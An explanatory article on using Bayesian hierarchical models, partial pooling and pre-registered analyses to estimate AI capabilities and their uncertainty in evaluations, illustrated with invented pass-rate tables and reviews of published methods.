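# Bayesian hierarchical models as pre-specified analyses for AI capability evaluations

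## Repeated runs, nested tasks and an analysis fixed in advance

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do in some domain, such as finding security flaws in software. Evaluators run the AI model on a limited set of tasks, usually several times each, to judge whether its ability has reached a threshold at which the developer has committed to adding safeguards. A Bayesian hierarchical model is a statistical model for analysing the results. It gives each task its own chance of success, links those chances through a shared distribution, and produces a probability that the AI model has reached the threshold. A pre-specified analysis is one that the evaluators write down and date before they see the results.

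### The shape of the data

Suppose an evaluator tests three AI models on six hacking tasks, with ten runs per model on each task. A run is one complete attempt that ends in a pass or a fail. The tasks are grouped into families of similar tasks, whose results tend to be correlated. These invented figures give the number of passes in ten runs.

| Task | Family | AI model A | AI model B | AI model C |
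|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web applications | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | Web applications | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | Web applications | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | Compiled programs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Compiled programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Cryptography | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Statisticians call such data nested because each run belongs to one task and each task to one family. Real evaluations have the same structure on a larger scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses a version of the data collected by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, that covers 26 AI models and 228 software tasks in 79 families. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes up to four levels, with runs inside questions, questions inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains.

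AI model A passed 22 of its 60 runs, or 36.7%. Treating those runs as independent evidence of its ability gives the score a standard error (the typical size of the error that chance produces) of √(0.367 × 0.633 / 60), or about 6 percentage points. That is too small, because the runs cover only six tasks and the score depends heavily on which six the evaluator picked. Repeating a task can also add little information. After A has failed task 5 nine times, a tenth failure is unsurprising. Taking the task as the unit, and working from the spread of the six pass rates, gives a standard error of 19 points, roughly what six independent runs would give. Sixty runs are plenty for estimating how often A passes these particular tasks, where the standard error is about 3 points, but a safety decision concerns the wider range of tasks for which the six are a sample.

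Families reduce the information further, because all of A's passes come from one family. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage of text. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error of an Anthropic AI model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading benchmark, the standard error rose by only 10%.

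How much information a repeated run adds also varies. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of run sets (all the runs of one AI model at one task) were all passes or all fails. A simpler statistical model, which predicts success from the time a task takes a person and treats runs as independent, implied about 60%. The gap arises because human time misses much of what makes a task hard for a particular AI model, and whatever it misses affects all of that model's runs at the task, even though one run does not influence the next. Luettgau and colleagues similarly found that most tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require reasoning and tool use, came out all passes or all fails over ten runs.

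Other data show more variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues scored by automated tests. Under identical settings, the gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts it would solve 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so a second or third run of that agent is informative.

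Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, put a number on the difference with the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation in results that lies between tasks and not between runs at the same task. On GAIA it ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.77, for GPT-5. Their formula for the variance of an average score shows why this matters when an evaluator plans a test:

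variance = σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

Here n is the number of tasks, T the number of runs per task, σ_b² the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task. With a fixed budget of nT runs, the second term does not change, so using more tasks with fewer runs each lowers the standard error. For 400 runs, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. They assume that the variance between tasks is five times the variance within tasks, although their GAIA results imply a ratio of at most about 3.4. With equal variances, the reduction would still be 65%. Miller calculates that if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but no amount of repetition cuts it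 by more than two thirds.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often cannot follow this advice, because good tasks are expensive to build. They end up with few tasks and many runs, as in the table.

### From passes to probabilities

The success probability, written p, is the chance that a given AI model succeeds at a given task in one run. It is a property of the pair, and nobody observes it directly. If p is the same in every run and the runs are independent once p is given, the number of passes k in n runs follows the binomial distribution:

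P(k passes in n runs) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k passes among n runs. The chance of exactly 3 passes in 10 runs is 0.27 if p = 0.3, 0.20 if p = 0.2, and 0.12 if p = 0.5, so a result of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a wide range of values of p.

Most of the statistical models in this field work with the logit of p, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.25 a logit of −1.10 and 0.9 a logit of 2.20. A logit can be any real number, so an analyst can add up effects on the logit scale (a more able AI model, a harder task) and the resulting probability will always lie between 0 and 1. The same change in logit changes the probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Adding 1 to the logit raises a success probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but one of 0.95 only to 0.98.

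Bayes' rule turns the observed passes into a statement about p. The analyst starts from a prior, a probability distribution for p that does not use the new results, and multiplies it by the probability of the results under each value of p. Rescaled so that its total is 1, the product is the posterior, the distribution of p given the results. For A's 3 passes in 10 runs at task 3 the steps are short:

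1. Take a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is the Beta(1, 1) distribution. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1).
2. The binomial formula gives the data a probability proportional to p³(1 − p)⁷.
3. The product of the two is p³(1 − p)⁷, which is the shape of a Beta(4, 8) distribution.

A uniform prior followed by s passes and f fails gives a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) posterior. Three passes and seven fails therefore give Beta(4, 8), whose mean is 4/12, or 0.33, slightly above the raw rate of 0.30. Its 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from 0.11 to 0.61. The more familiar 95% confidence interval instead guarantees that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value.

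The method is most useful when scores are near 0% or 100%. A failed all ten runs at task 5, and the textbook standard error for a score of 0% is exactly zero, which would imply certainty that A can never pass. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1, 11), and the 95% credible interval for A's success probability is 0.002 to 0.28.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the truth 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. When the questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian analysis that represented the clusters achieved its stated coverage at every sample size. The test somewhat favoured the Bayesian analysis, because the simulated data came from the same distributions it used as priors.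 When the two did not match, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the textbook ones. Real evaluations don't allow this check, because nobody knows an AI model's true success probability.

The calculation for task 3 did not use results from the other five tasks. A hierarchical model uses those results to help set the prior for task 3, and doing the same for every task pulls each estimate towards the group average.

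### Capability thresholds

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out when they will test their AI models and how the results bear on further development and release. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, describes the common pattern. The developer sets capability thresholds in advance by naming capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some frameworks require a listed set of safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, while others require a further assessment of the risk that remains after mitigation.

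A threshold of this kind is described in words, so before an evaluator can compare it with pass/fail results, someone has to choose tasks that represent the capability and a pass rate that counts as having it. The justification for both choices has to come from threat modelling, the analysis of how an attack would proceed. A statistical model can estimate the probability that an AI model's success rate exceeds 25%, but it cannot show that 25% was the right cutoff.

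Luettgau and colleagues use a risk threshold of 25% as an illustration. A score of 75% is clearly above it, but they ask whether anyone would treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, those two scores differ by two answers, while the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points even if the questions are fully independent. An AI model that scored 24.9% could easily score above 25% on a second evaluation. In the six-task example, the uncertainty is more than ten times larger.

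A posterior replaces the yes-or-no reading of a score with a probability. For task 3, the Beta(4, 8) distribution gives a 0.71 probability that the success probability is above 0.25. A decision rule sets how high that figure must be before a developer acts.

### Fixing the analysis before the results

Researchers pre-specify an analysis by committing to how they will draw a conclusion from the results before any of them has seen those results. They record the commitment in a dated document that others can check.

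Fixing the analysis in advance is best established in medicine. Regulators expect the sponsor of a drug trial to name the main outcome and the main analysis before anyone learns which patients received the drug. A trial records many outcomes, and if a test wrongly favours a useless drug 5% of the time, testing twenty independent outcomes gives a 64% chance of at least one false success. A sponsor who could pick the main outcome afterwards could report that false success. The argument applies to AI evaluation by analogy, but trial experience does not show how often AI evaluators pick outcomes after seeing the results.

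The table shows how much an evaluator's choice of analysis could change the result. Suppose the threshold is 25%. AI model A scores 36.7% if all runs are pooled. Dropping task 1, which seems uninformative because A always passes it, gives 24.0%. Averaging within each family first, so that three web tasks do not outweigh the single cryptography task, gives 24.4%. Counting a task as solved if any run passes gives 50%, and requiring all ten runs to pass gives 17%. Each choice is defensible, but three of the five scores fall below the threshold. Analysts of real data face the same choice of weights. Nguyen and Fithian compared their statistical models under three schemes: equal weight per task, equal weight per family, and a compromise that METR uses.

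Researchers make other choices before averaging the results. Under the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), they disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried and which AI models they tested during development. If another AI model grades the answers, they fix its version and instructions in advance. They also decide whether to exclude refused or malformed responses, retry them, fill them in or count them as a separate category. If four of A's seven failures at task 3 had been refusals, excluding them would raise its success rate on that task from 30% to 50%.

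Two proposals for reporting evaluations extend advance commitment to the choice of tasks and the conclusions drawn from results. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a verifiable plan, made before anyone builds the evaluation, with criteria for selecting or excluding tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion about risk. For full credit, they must also disclose whether they registered this beforehand, in public or with a credible third party.

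Evaluators can make such a commitment before the AI model under test exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) piloted its protocol on 14 released AI models and registered it on 25 March 2026. The protocol fixed the datasets, 11 configurations, the rules for reading and excluding outputs, and the numerical thresholds. The researchers then applied it to six AI models released later, the first of which served as the confirmatory test. The paper is about p-hacking, which means trying variations until a wanted result appears, rather than dangerous capabilities, but the timetable would suit a developer who tests each new release on the same tasks.

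Pre-specifying an analysis only prevents researchers from choosing among defensible analyses after they see the results. A plan that weights tasks poorly will still give a poor answer, even without any manipulation.

A hierarchical model requires more such choices than a simple average does: which tasks form a family, what distribution links them, and what prior to set on how much they differ. Luettgau and colleagues accept that priors give analysts extra freedom, but reply that analysts can state their priors before the analysis so that others can criticise them. Without a dated commitment, though, readers of the finished work cannot tell which other priors the analysts tried.

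Researchers have mostly proposed hierarchical analysis and advance specification separately. The case for hierarchical models rests partly on real evaluation data and partly on simulation, while much of the case for fixing an analysis in advance comes from other sciences. A pre-specified hierarchical analysis combines the two. Before the first scored run, the evaluators commit to the statistical model, the prior and the rule for acting on the posterior.

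## Partial pooling: estimating each task with help from the others

An evaluator who has run one AI model on several tasks can estimate the model's success probability on each task in three ways. Complete pooling gives every task the same estimate, the overall pass rate. No pooling uses each task's own pass rate. Partial pooling puts each estimate between those two values, depending on how many runs the task had and how much the tasks differ.

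Suppose an AI model attempts six tasks ten times each and passes 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 runs (invented figures again). Its overall pass rate is 15/60, or 0.25. Complete pooling assigns a success probability of 0.25 to all six tasks, which is hard to believe for the last one. If that were its true success probability, the model would pass eight or more runs in only about one of every 2,400 sets of ten.

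An analysis without pooling uses the observed pass rates of 0.00 and 0.80 as its estimates, but ten runs are too few to make those estimates reliable. A model with a 0.1 chance of passing a task will fail all ten runs about 35% of the time. The highest of several noisy pass rates is also more likely to be too high than too low, because good luck helps put a task at the top.

### A shared distribution for the tasks

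Partial pooling rests on one added assumption, that the six success probabilities come from a common distribution. Whether the tasks belong in one group at all is a separate question, which the arithmetic cannot settle. The simplest version uses the Beta distribution. Write p_j for the success probability of task j and k_j for its passes in n_j runs, and read "~" as "is drawn from":

k_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

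p_j ~ Beta(κμ, κ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the group mean and κ, the concentration, measures how tightly the tasks cluster around it. With μ = 0.25, the standard deviation of the tasks' success probabilities is 0.25 at κ = 2, 0.13 at κ = 10 and 0.06 at κ = 50.

The group distribution acts as the prior for each task, so Bayes' rule works as it did for a single task. The posterior is Beta(κμ + k_j, κ(1 − μ) + n_j − k_j), and its mean is

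estimate = (κμ + k_j) / (κ + n_j)

The formula adds κ imaginary runs to the task's real ones, with a share μ of them passes. An equivalent reading is a weighted average, in which the task's own pass rate has weight n_j/(n_j + κ) and the group mean has the rest. The uniform prior of the earlier single-task calculation is the special case μ = 0.5 and κ = 2. These are the estimates for the six tasks with μ = 0.25:

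| Passes in ten runs | No pooling | κ = 2 | κ = 10 | κ = 50 | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1 (two tasks) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Shrinkage is the movement from the second column towards the last. The task with eight passes moves furthest because it is furthest from the group mean. Its own ten runs get a weight of 83% in its estimate at κ = 2, 50% at κ = 10 and 17% at κ = 50. More runs would reduce the shrinkage. With 80 passes in 100 runs, the estimate at κ = 10 would be 0.75.

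The average of the six estimates is 0.25 in every column. When all tasks have the same number of runs and μ equals the overall pass rate, shrinkage changes the estimates for individual tasks but not their average. It therefore matters more to a decision about one alarming task than to a decision about the average score.

Most hierarchical models for AI evaluations put the shared distribution on the logit scale instead. The second line of the statistical model then becomes two:

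logit(p_j) = θ_j

θ_j ~ Normal(m, τ)

The group mean m is now a logit, and τ is the between-task spread, with a small τ doing the work of a large κ. No simple formula gives the posterior mean, but the most probable value of θ_j satisfies

k_j − n_j p_j = (θ_j − m) / τ²

The left side is the number of observed passes minus the number expected under p_j, and the right side is the pull towards the group. With m set to the logit of 0.25 and τ = 1, solving for p_j gives 0.63 for the task with eight passes and 0.10 for the task with none. Reducing τ to 0.25 lowers the estimate for the eight-pass task to 0.31.

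### Estimating the group from the same results

The table fixed μ and κ by hand. A full hierarchical analysis treats both as unknown, gives each a prior, and updates them with the results from all the tasks. The strength of the shrinkage then depends on both the priors and how much the tasks turn out to differ.

The update works by asking how probable the observed passes are under each value of κ. Averaging the binomial formula over all the success probabilities that the group distribution allows gives

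P(k passes | μ, κ) = C(n, k) · B(κμ + k, κ(1 − μ) + n − k) / B(κμ, κ(1 − μ))

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying this across the six tasks, with μ held at 0.25, makes the results about 15 times as probable under κ = 2 as under κ = 50, and about 8 times as probable under κ = 10 as under κ = 50. An analyst who had considered only those three values, and thought them equally likely beforehand, would now give them probabilities of 63%, 33% and 4%. The estimate for the last task is the average of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.34 with those weights, which is 0.63.

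Uncertainty about κ also widens the posterior. For the last task, its standard deviation is 0.13 with κ fixed at 2 and 0.11 with κ fixed at 10, but 0.16 when all three values remain possible. An analyst who estimates κ first and then treats it as known therefore reports too narrow an interval. The same applies to μ, which has a standard error of about 12 points here when the task is the unit of analysis.

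Six tasks give little information about between-task spread. The best-fitting κ is between 3 and 4, but it makes these results only a little over twice as probable as κ = 10 does. Most of the evidence about κ comes from the task with eight passes, a result about 30 times as probable under κ = 2 as under κ = 50, while the other five results together are about twice as probable under κ = 50. Dropping the eight-pass task as an outlier would therefore change the estimates for the rest. With so few tasks, the prior on the spread also visibly affects the estimates.

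The posterior of the complete Beta version has no closed form (*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2025). Analysts usually approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation that draws thousands of values of all the unknowns in proportion to their posterior probability. Partial pooling predates the evaluation of language models. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) analysed two classifiers jointly across many data sets and found lower estimation error than with the usual average on each data set.

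### HiBayES on benchmark data

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES, their software for fitting such statistical models, on three use cases. They collected the data by running AI models on public benchmarks. They report 95% highest posterior density intervals, the narrowest ranges that contain 95% of the posterior probability.

**One AI model, two domains.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, once each. The statistical model pools across the two domains:

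correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

logit(p_j) = domain_j

domain_j ~ Normal(m, σ)

The estimated success probability was 0.47 for coding (interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). Luettgau and colleagues infer a difference because the intervals do not overlap. For comparison they ran a dependent-samples t-test, which also found one (t = 27.30, p < 0.001). They correctly object that this test needs two lists of equal length, so an analyst must either pad the shorter list or discard data from the longer one. But few statisticians would choose this test here, because coding and reasoning questions are not pairs. A two-sample test accepts unequal lists, and by that test the 37-point gap is about 25 standard errors.

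Luettgau and colleagues also compare their intervals with the standard errors of the raw means, which are much narrower, and warn that the standard errors can lead to overconfidence. Part of the gap arises because one standard error on each side of a mean covers about 68%, while their intervals cover 95%. Textbook 95% intervals for these sample sizes would run from about 0.44 to 0.50 and from 0.83 to 0.85, almost the same as the hierarchical ones, because partial pooling changes very little when each domain has thousands of questions.

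The two analyses give different overall scores. Averaging all 8,025 answers gives about 0.78, which is weighted toward reasoning because most of the questions came from that domain. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domain scores, and its interval spans both of theirs. Simply averaging the two domain scores would give the same midpoint, but the hierarchical model adds an interval that reflects how far apart the domains are. Two domains are still too few to give a good idea of how a third would turn out.

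**Two AI models, four benchmarks.** The same questions, divided into their four source benchmarks, served to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. The coding benchmarks were MBPP (257 questions) and DS-1000 (1,000), and the reasoning benchmarks were BoolQ (3,270) and RACE-H (3,498). The statistical model has a level for each layer of the data. Its equations are equivalent to these, with i for the AI model, j for the domain and k for the benchmark:

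logit(p_ijk) ~ Normal(domain_ij, σ_benchmark)

domain_ij ~ Normal(ability_i, σ_domain)

ability_i ~ Normal(m, σ_AI model)

Each benchmark score shrinks towards the AI model's average in that domain, and each domain average shrinks towards the AI model's overall ability. Two-sample t-tests found GPT-4o better on DS-1000 (t = 6.02) and BoolQ (t = 5.18). The hierarchical intervals led to the same two conclusions:

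| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 0.34 to 0.40 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| BoolQ | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.80 to 0.83 |

Luettgau and colleagues describe the differences as similar to those from conventional statistics. They claim their analysis has the advantage of showing how large each difference is, since the gap on BoolQ is visibly smaller than the one on DS-1000, but a confidence interval for each difference would show this too. A more practical advantage is that the equations extend to a third AI model or a fifth benchmark without a new kind of test. Neither their analysis nor the conventional one accounts for both AI models facing the same questions, so neither removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

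The third use case is closest to a capability evaluation. Luettgau and colleagues ran o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview on the 165 agent tasks in GAIA, aiming for ten runs per task in each configuration. They varied the reasoning effort of o1 and o3-mini and ran the other two models without extended reasoning. The 11,650 runs are unevenly distributed. GPT-4.5-preview has 789, fewer than half of the intended 1,650.

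Since most tasks came out all passes or all fails, they added a Beta layer between the logit equation and the runs:

correct ~ Binomial(n, θ)

θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

logit(p) = AI model + difficulty level + effect of reasoning effort + task

The parameter φ corresponds to κ, and p corresponds to the group mean, which now depends on the AI model, the task and the settings. The task term describes difficulty that all the AI models share, and the Beta layer adds variation specific to one AI model on one task. When pφ and (1 − p)φ are both below 1, the Beta distribution has peaks at 0 and 1, which matches the pattern of all passes or all fails.

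Luettgau and colleagues tested whether the Beta layer was worth including by comparing three models using WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data and penalises extra flexibility. The full model, with both the Beta layer and reasoning effort, did better than the same model without the Beta layer and better than a null model with neither. This is good evidence for the Beta layer. It is weaker evidence for their other conclusion, that reasoning effort matters, because the full model differs from the null model in both respects. The estimated effects of effort support that conclusion better. They were positive for o3-mini at every difficulty level and for o1 on easy and medium tasks, but o1's interval on the hardest tasks included zero.

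Buran and Čadek obtained a similar result on different data in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*. They fitted a hierarchical model with and without a Beta layer to results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for tool-using agents. The layer markedly improved the fit on both. It left the ranking of agents almost unchanged (a correlation of at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty, which matters when two agents perform similarly.

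Large differences between tasks also limit how much partial pooling can improve the estimate for any single task. In the Beta version, the intraclass correlation equals 1/(κ + 1), so the values that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA correspond to a κ between 2.3 and 0.3. With ten runs per task, a task's own pass rate would have a weight of 81% to 97% in its estimate, and the other tasks would hardly change it. With a single run per task, the weight would be 30% to 77%. On agent tasks with many repeats, a hierarchical model is therefore useful mainly because it gives a realistic uncertainty for the wider range of tasks.

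### Hierarchical models against the bootstrap

An evaluator can allow for grouped data without choosing a prior by using the bootstrap. It draws many new data sets from the observed one, with replacement, recomputes the score each time, and uses the spread of the results to estimate uncertainty. The estimate depends on what the analyst resamples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two versions for nested data, such as texts written by different people. The cluster bootstrap resamples people and keeps all the texts of each person it draws. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples texts within each person, which gives wider intervals.

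*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) applies hierarchical resampling to agents that operate a computer. It resamples scenarios within each application, then the environment's settings, then the runs. Resampling only the runs greatly understates uncertainty because it leaves out the differences between scenarios and settings.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, sets these approaches against each other. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods:

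- naive confidence intervals, which treat all results as independent
- an item-level bootstrap, which resamples questions without regard to their groups
- a cluster bootstrap
- hierarchical Bayesian regression.

Two of the use cases apply the methods to question-answering benchmarks. The third applies them to an agent benchmark and also compares them as data become scarce. The naive intervals and the item-level bootstrap gave biased estimates that could lead an evaluator to see differences between AI models that are not there. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the groups, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. Hierarchical regression gave less biased estimates on the question-answering benchmarks and the most stable ones on the agent benchmark. Its estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the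 cluster bootstrap.

The six-task example shows why a cluster bootstrap works poorly with few groups. Each resample draws six tasks with replacement, and about a third of the resamples miss the eight-pass task. Those resamples have an average score of around 0.14, compared with 0.25 for the full data. A task with no passes also stays at exactly zero in every resample, so the bootstrap ignores the possibility that the task is hard but has a pass rate above zero.

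The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence. First, it is probably not independent of HiBayES, the software it favours. It implements all its statistical models in HiBayES and follows the same pattern of three use cases, and all five HiBayES authors are on the poster programme of the ICML workshop *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (July 2026). The programme lists authors without titles, so their link to this paper is an inference. Second, papers at the workshop were ICML submissions of at most eight pages, outside the conference's archived proceedings.

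The other weakness is in the measures of bias and stability. Without known success probabilities, an analyst can judge bias only against a chosen reference, and a reference that weights groups equally will favour methods that do the same. A hierarchical estimate could also be fairly stable but inaccurate, because as data become scarce it depends more on its prior, which stays the same even if it is wrong. Simulated data with a known answer would let an analyst check accuracy separately from stability, but the analyst would have to assume how the data arise.

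Evidence from other groups is mixed. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes two AI models that differ across three tasks, one of which has few questions. A bootstrap interval for the difference ran from −0.059 to 0.0097. Because it included zero, a reader would have concluded that the two AI models performed equally. A hierarchical model with prior information about the tasks reduced the noise from the small task. This is a single example, and part of the error comes from misreading the interval, since an interval that includes zero shows only that the data are inconclusive.

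*HSPR* (2026), which estimates a software agent's score on a whole benchmark from a selection of its tasks, tests more directly what the hierarchy contributes. It compares the full model's errors across 133 agent configurations with those of a version that has no group-level variation and chooses its own tasks. On individual benchmarks, none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hierarchy may still improve accuracy, but any gain was too small or too uneven to establish benchmark by benchmark.

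*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a package that uses only frequentist methods, which do without priors and rest on how a procedure performs over repeated samples. Its developers concede that one of their recommendations for confidence intervals counts in favour of Bayesian methods. They think the choice between the two schools matters less than ending the common practice of reporting no uncertainty.

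### Similar prompts and related subjects

All these analyses take the groups as given, but sometimes nobody has labelled them, as when a benchmark contains many slightly different versions of the same prompt. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for hidden groups by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. They then computed the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for strongly clustered ones. Across the 15 benchmarks and subsets they examined, it ranged from 0.609 for the copyright prompts of HarmBench to 0.896 for the world history questions of MMLU.

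Their statistical model treats the number of clusters as unknown:

1. Draw a number of clusters S from a prior centred on about half the number of prompts.
2. Group the prompts into S clusters by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Give every prompt in a cluster the same success probability, with a uniform prior.
4. Average the clusters with equal weight, so that twenty versions of one prompt count once.
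5. Repeat for many values of S, giving more weight to the values under which the observed results are more probable.

Llewellyn and colleagues tried this on four sets of attack prompts from the security-testing toolkit Garak, with 25 runs of each prompt on two small AI models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. Clustering reduced the error in predicting results by between 4% and 73%. Methods that treat all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For prompts that involve ANSI escape codes (control codes for text terminals), the correction changed the comparison between the two AI models. The table gives the estimated success rates, with 95% intervals:

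| Method | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts independent | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.40) | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.28) |
| Clusters from embeddings | 0.26 (0.24 to 0.28) | 0.24 (0.24 to 0.24) |
| Clusters from human labels | 0.20 (0.20 to 0.20) | 0.23 (0.23 to 0.24) |

A gap of 10 points shrinks to 2 when the clusters come from embeddings, and reverses when they come from human labels. The corrected intervals are narrower than the uncorrected ones, even though the method finds fewer independent samples, because they describe the average over the clusters in this benchmark, which 25 runs per prompt measure precisely. They do not include the uncertainty from having sampled these particular clusters. For Mamba-2.8B, the estimate with human labels falls outside the interval from embeddings, so the choice of grouping matters more here than one would judge from the intervals.

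Llewellyn and colleagues' model does little partial pooling, although they call it hierarchical. For any given number of clusters, it pools tasks completely within each cluster and not at all between clusters, because each cluster has its own uniform prior. They suggest letting success probabilities vary within a cluster as an extension. For a dangerous-capability evaluation with a handful of hand-built tasks, experts can usually identify the task families themselves, so the method would be more useful for checking whether two supposedly different tasks are near-copies.

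Pooling can also extend across subjects. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the answers of 4,272 AI models to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. The subjects have between 91 and 1,534 questions each, so scores for the smallest are much noisier than scores for the largest. AI models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, and the correlation between scores in a pair of subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

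Xie and colleagues' method gives each AI model an ability in every subject and an overall ability. It chooses the values that maximize the fit to the answers minus a penalty, which grows as the subject abilities diverge from the overall one. The size of the penalty controls the shrinkage, as κ does in the six-task example. Subjects with fewer questions borrow more from the rest. The method has no prior or posterior, so shrinkage does not require Bayesian statistics. In simulations, it outperformed the other methods that Xie and colleagues tested.

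The high correlations may partly reflect which AI models are in the data. Only about 2% came from the official accounts of major developers, and the other 98% are community variants of a fairly small set of related systems. MMLU also consists entirely of multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who wanted to use software task results to improve an estimate of hacking ability would need evidence that the two abilities rise together, and a median correlation of 0.916 across school and university subjects doesn't show that.

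## Task difficulty, and what a capability estimate is an estimate of

A shared distribution treats tasks as interchangeable draws, but tasks differ in difficulty, so a pass rate depends on the evaluator's choice of tasks as well as the AI model's ability. Replacing two hard tasks with two easy ones raises the score even though the AI model has not changed. Item-response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, separates ability from difficulty by giving each test-taker an ability parameter and each question a difficulty parameter.

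### Ability minus difficulty

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the logit of the success probability is a subtraction:

logit(p_ij) = a_i − d_j

Here a_i is the ability of AI model i and d_j is the difficulty of task j. When the two are equal, the AI model has an even chance of success. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a success probability of 0.88 on a task of difficulty −1, 0.50 on one of difficulty 1 and 0.12 on one of difficulty 3.

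The invented results for AI models A, B and C on six hacking tasks show how difficulty and ability are estimated. C passed task 1 in six of ten runs and task 2 in two of ten. Those rates have logits of 0.41 and −1.39, so task 2 is about 1.8 logits harder than task 1. A passed task 2 nine times and task 3 three times, which makes task 3 about 3.0 logits harder than task 2. B passed task 3 seven times and task 4 twice, which makes task 4 about 2.2 logits harder than task 3. If task 1's difficulty is set to zero, the difficulties of tasks 1 to 4 are 0, 1.8, 4.8 and 7.1, and the abilities are 0.4 for C, 4.0 for A and 5.7 for B. A proper fit would use every result, but these rough values already agree with the results left out. For example, they imply that A has a 0.04 probability of passing task 4, where it failed all ten runs.

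An AI model's results are most informative about the tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. B's ten passes at task 1 show only that task 1 is easy for B. No AI model passed task 5 or task 6, so the results put no upper limit on the difficulty of either. An analyst needs a shared distribution of difficulties, or a prior, to keep those two difficulty estimates finite.

Because abilities and difficulties lie on one scale, an analyst can compare AI models that attempted different tasks, provided that the sets of tasks overlap enough. This assumes that one number can describe each AI model and one number each task. The assumption fails for an AI model that is unusually good at cryptography for its general level. The two-parameter version relaxes the assumption slightly by giving each task a second number, its discrimination, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty.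 A task with high discrimination separates strong AI models from weak ones sharply.

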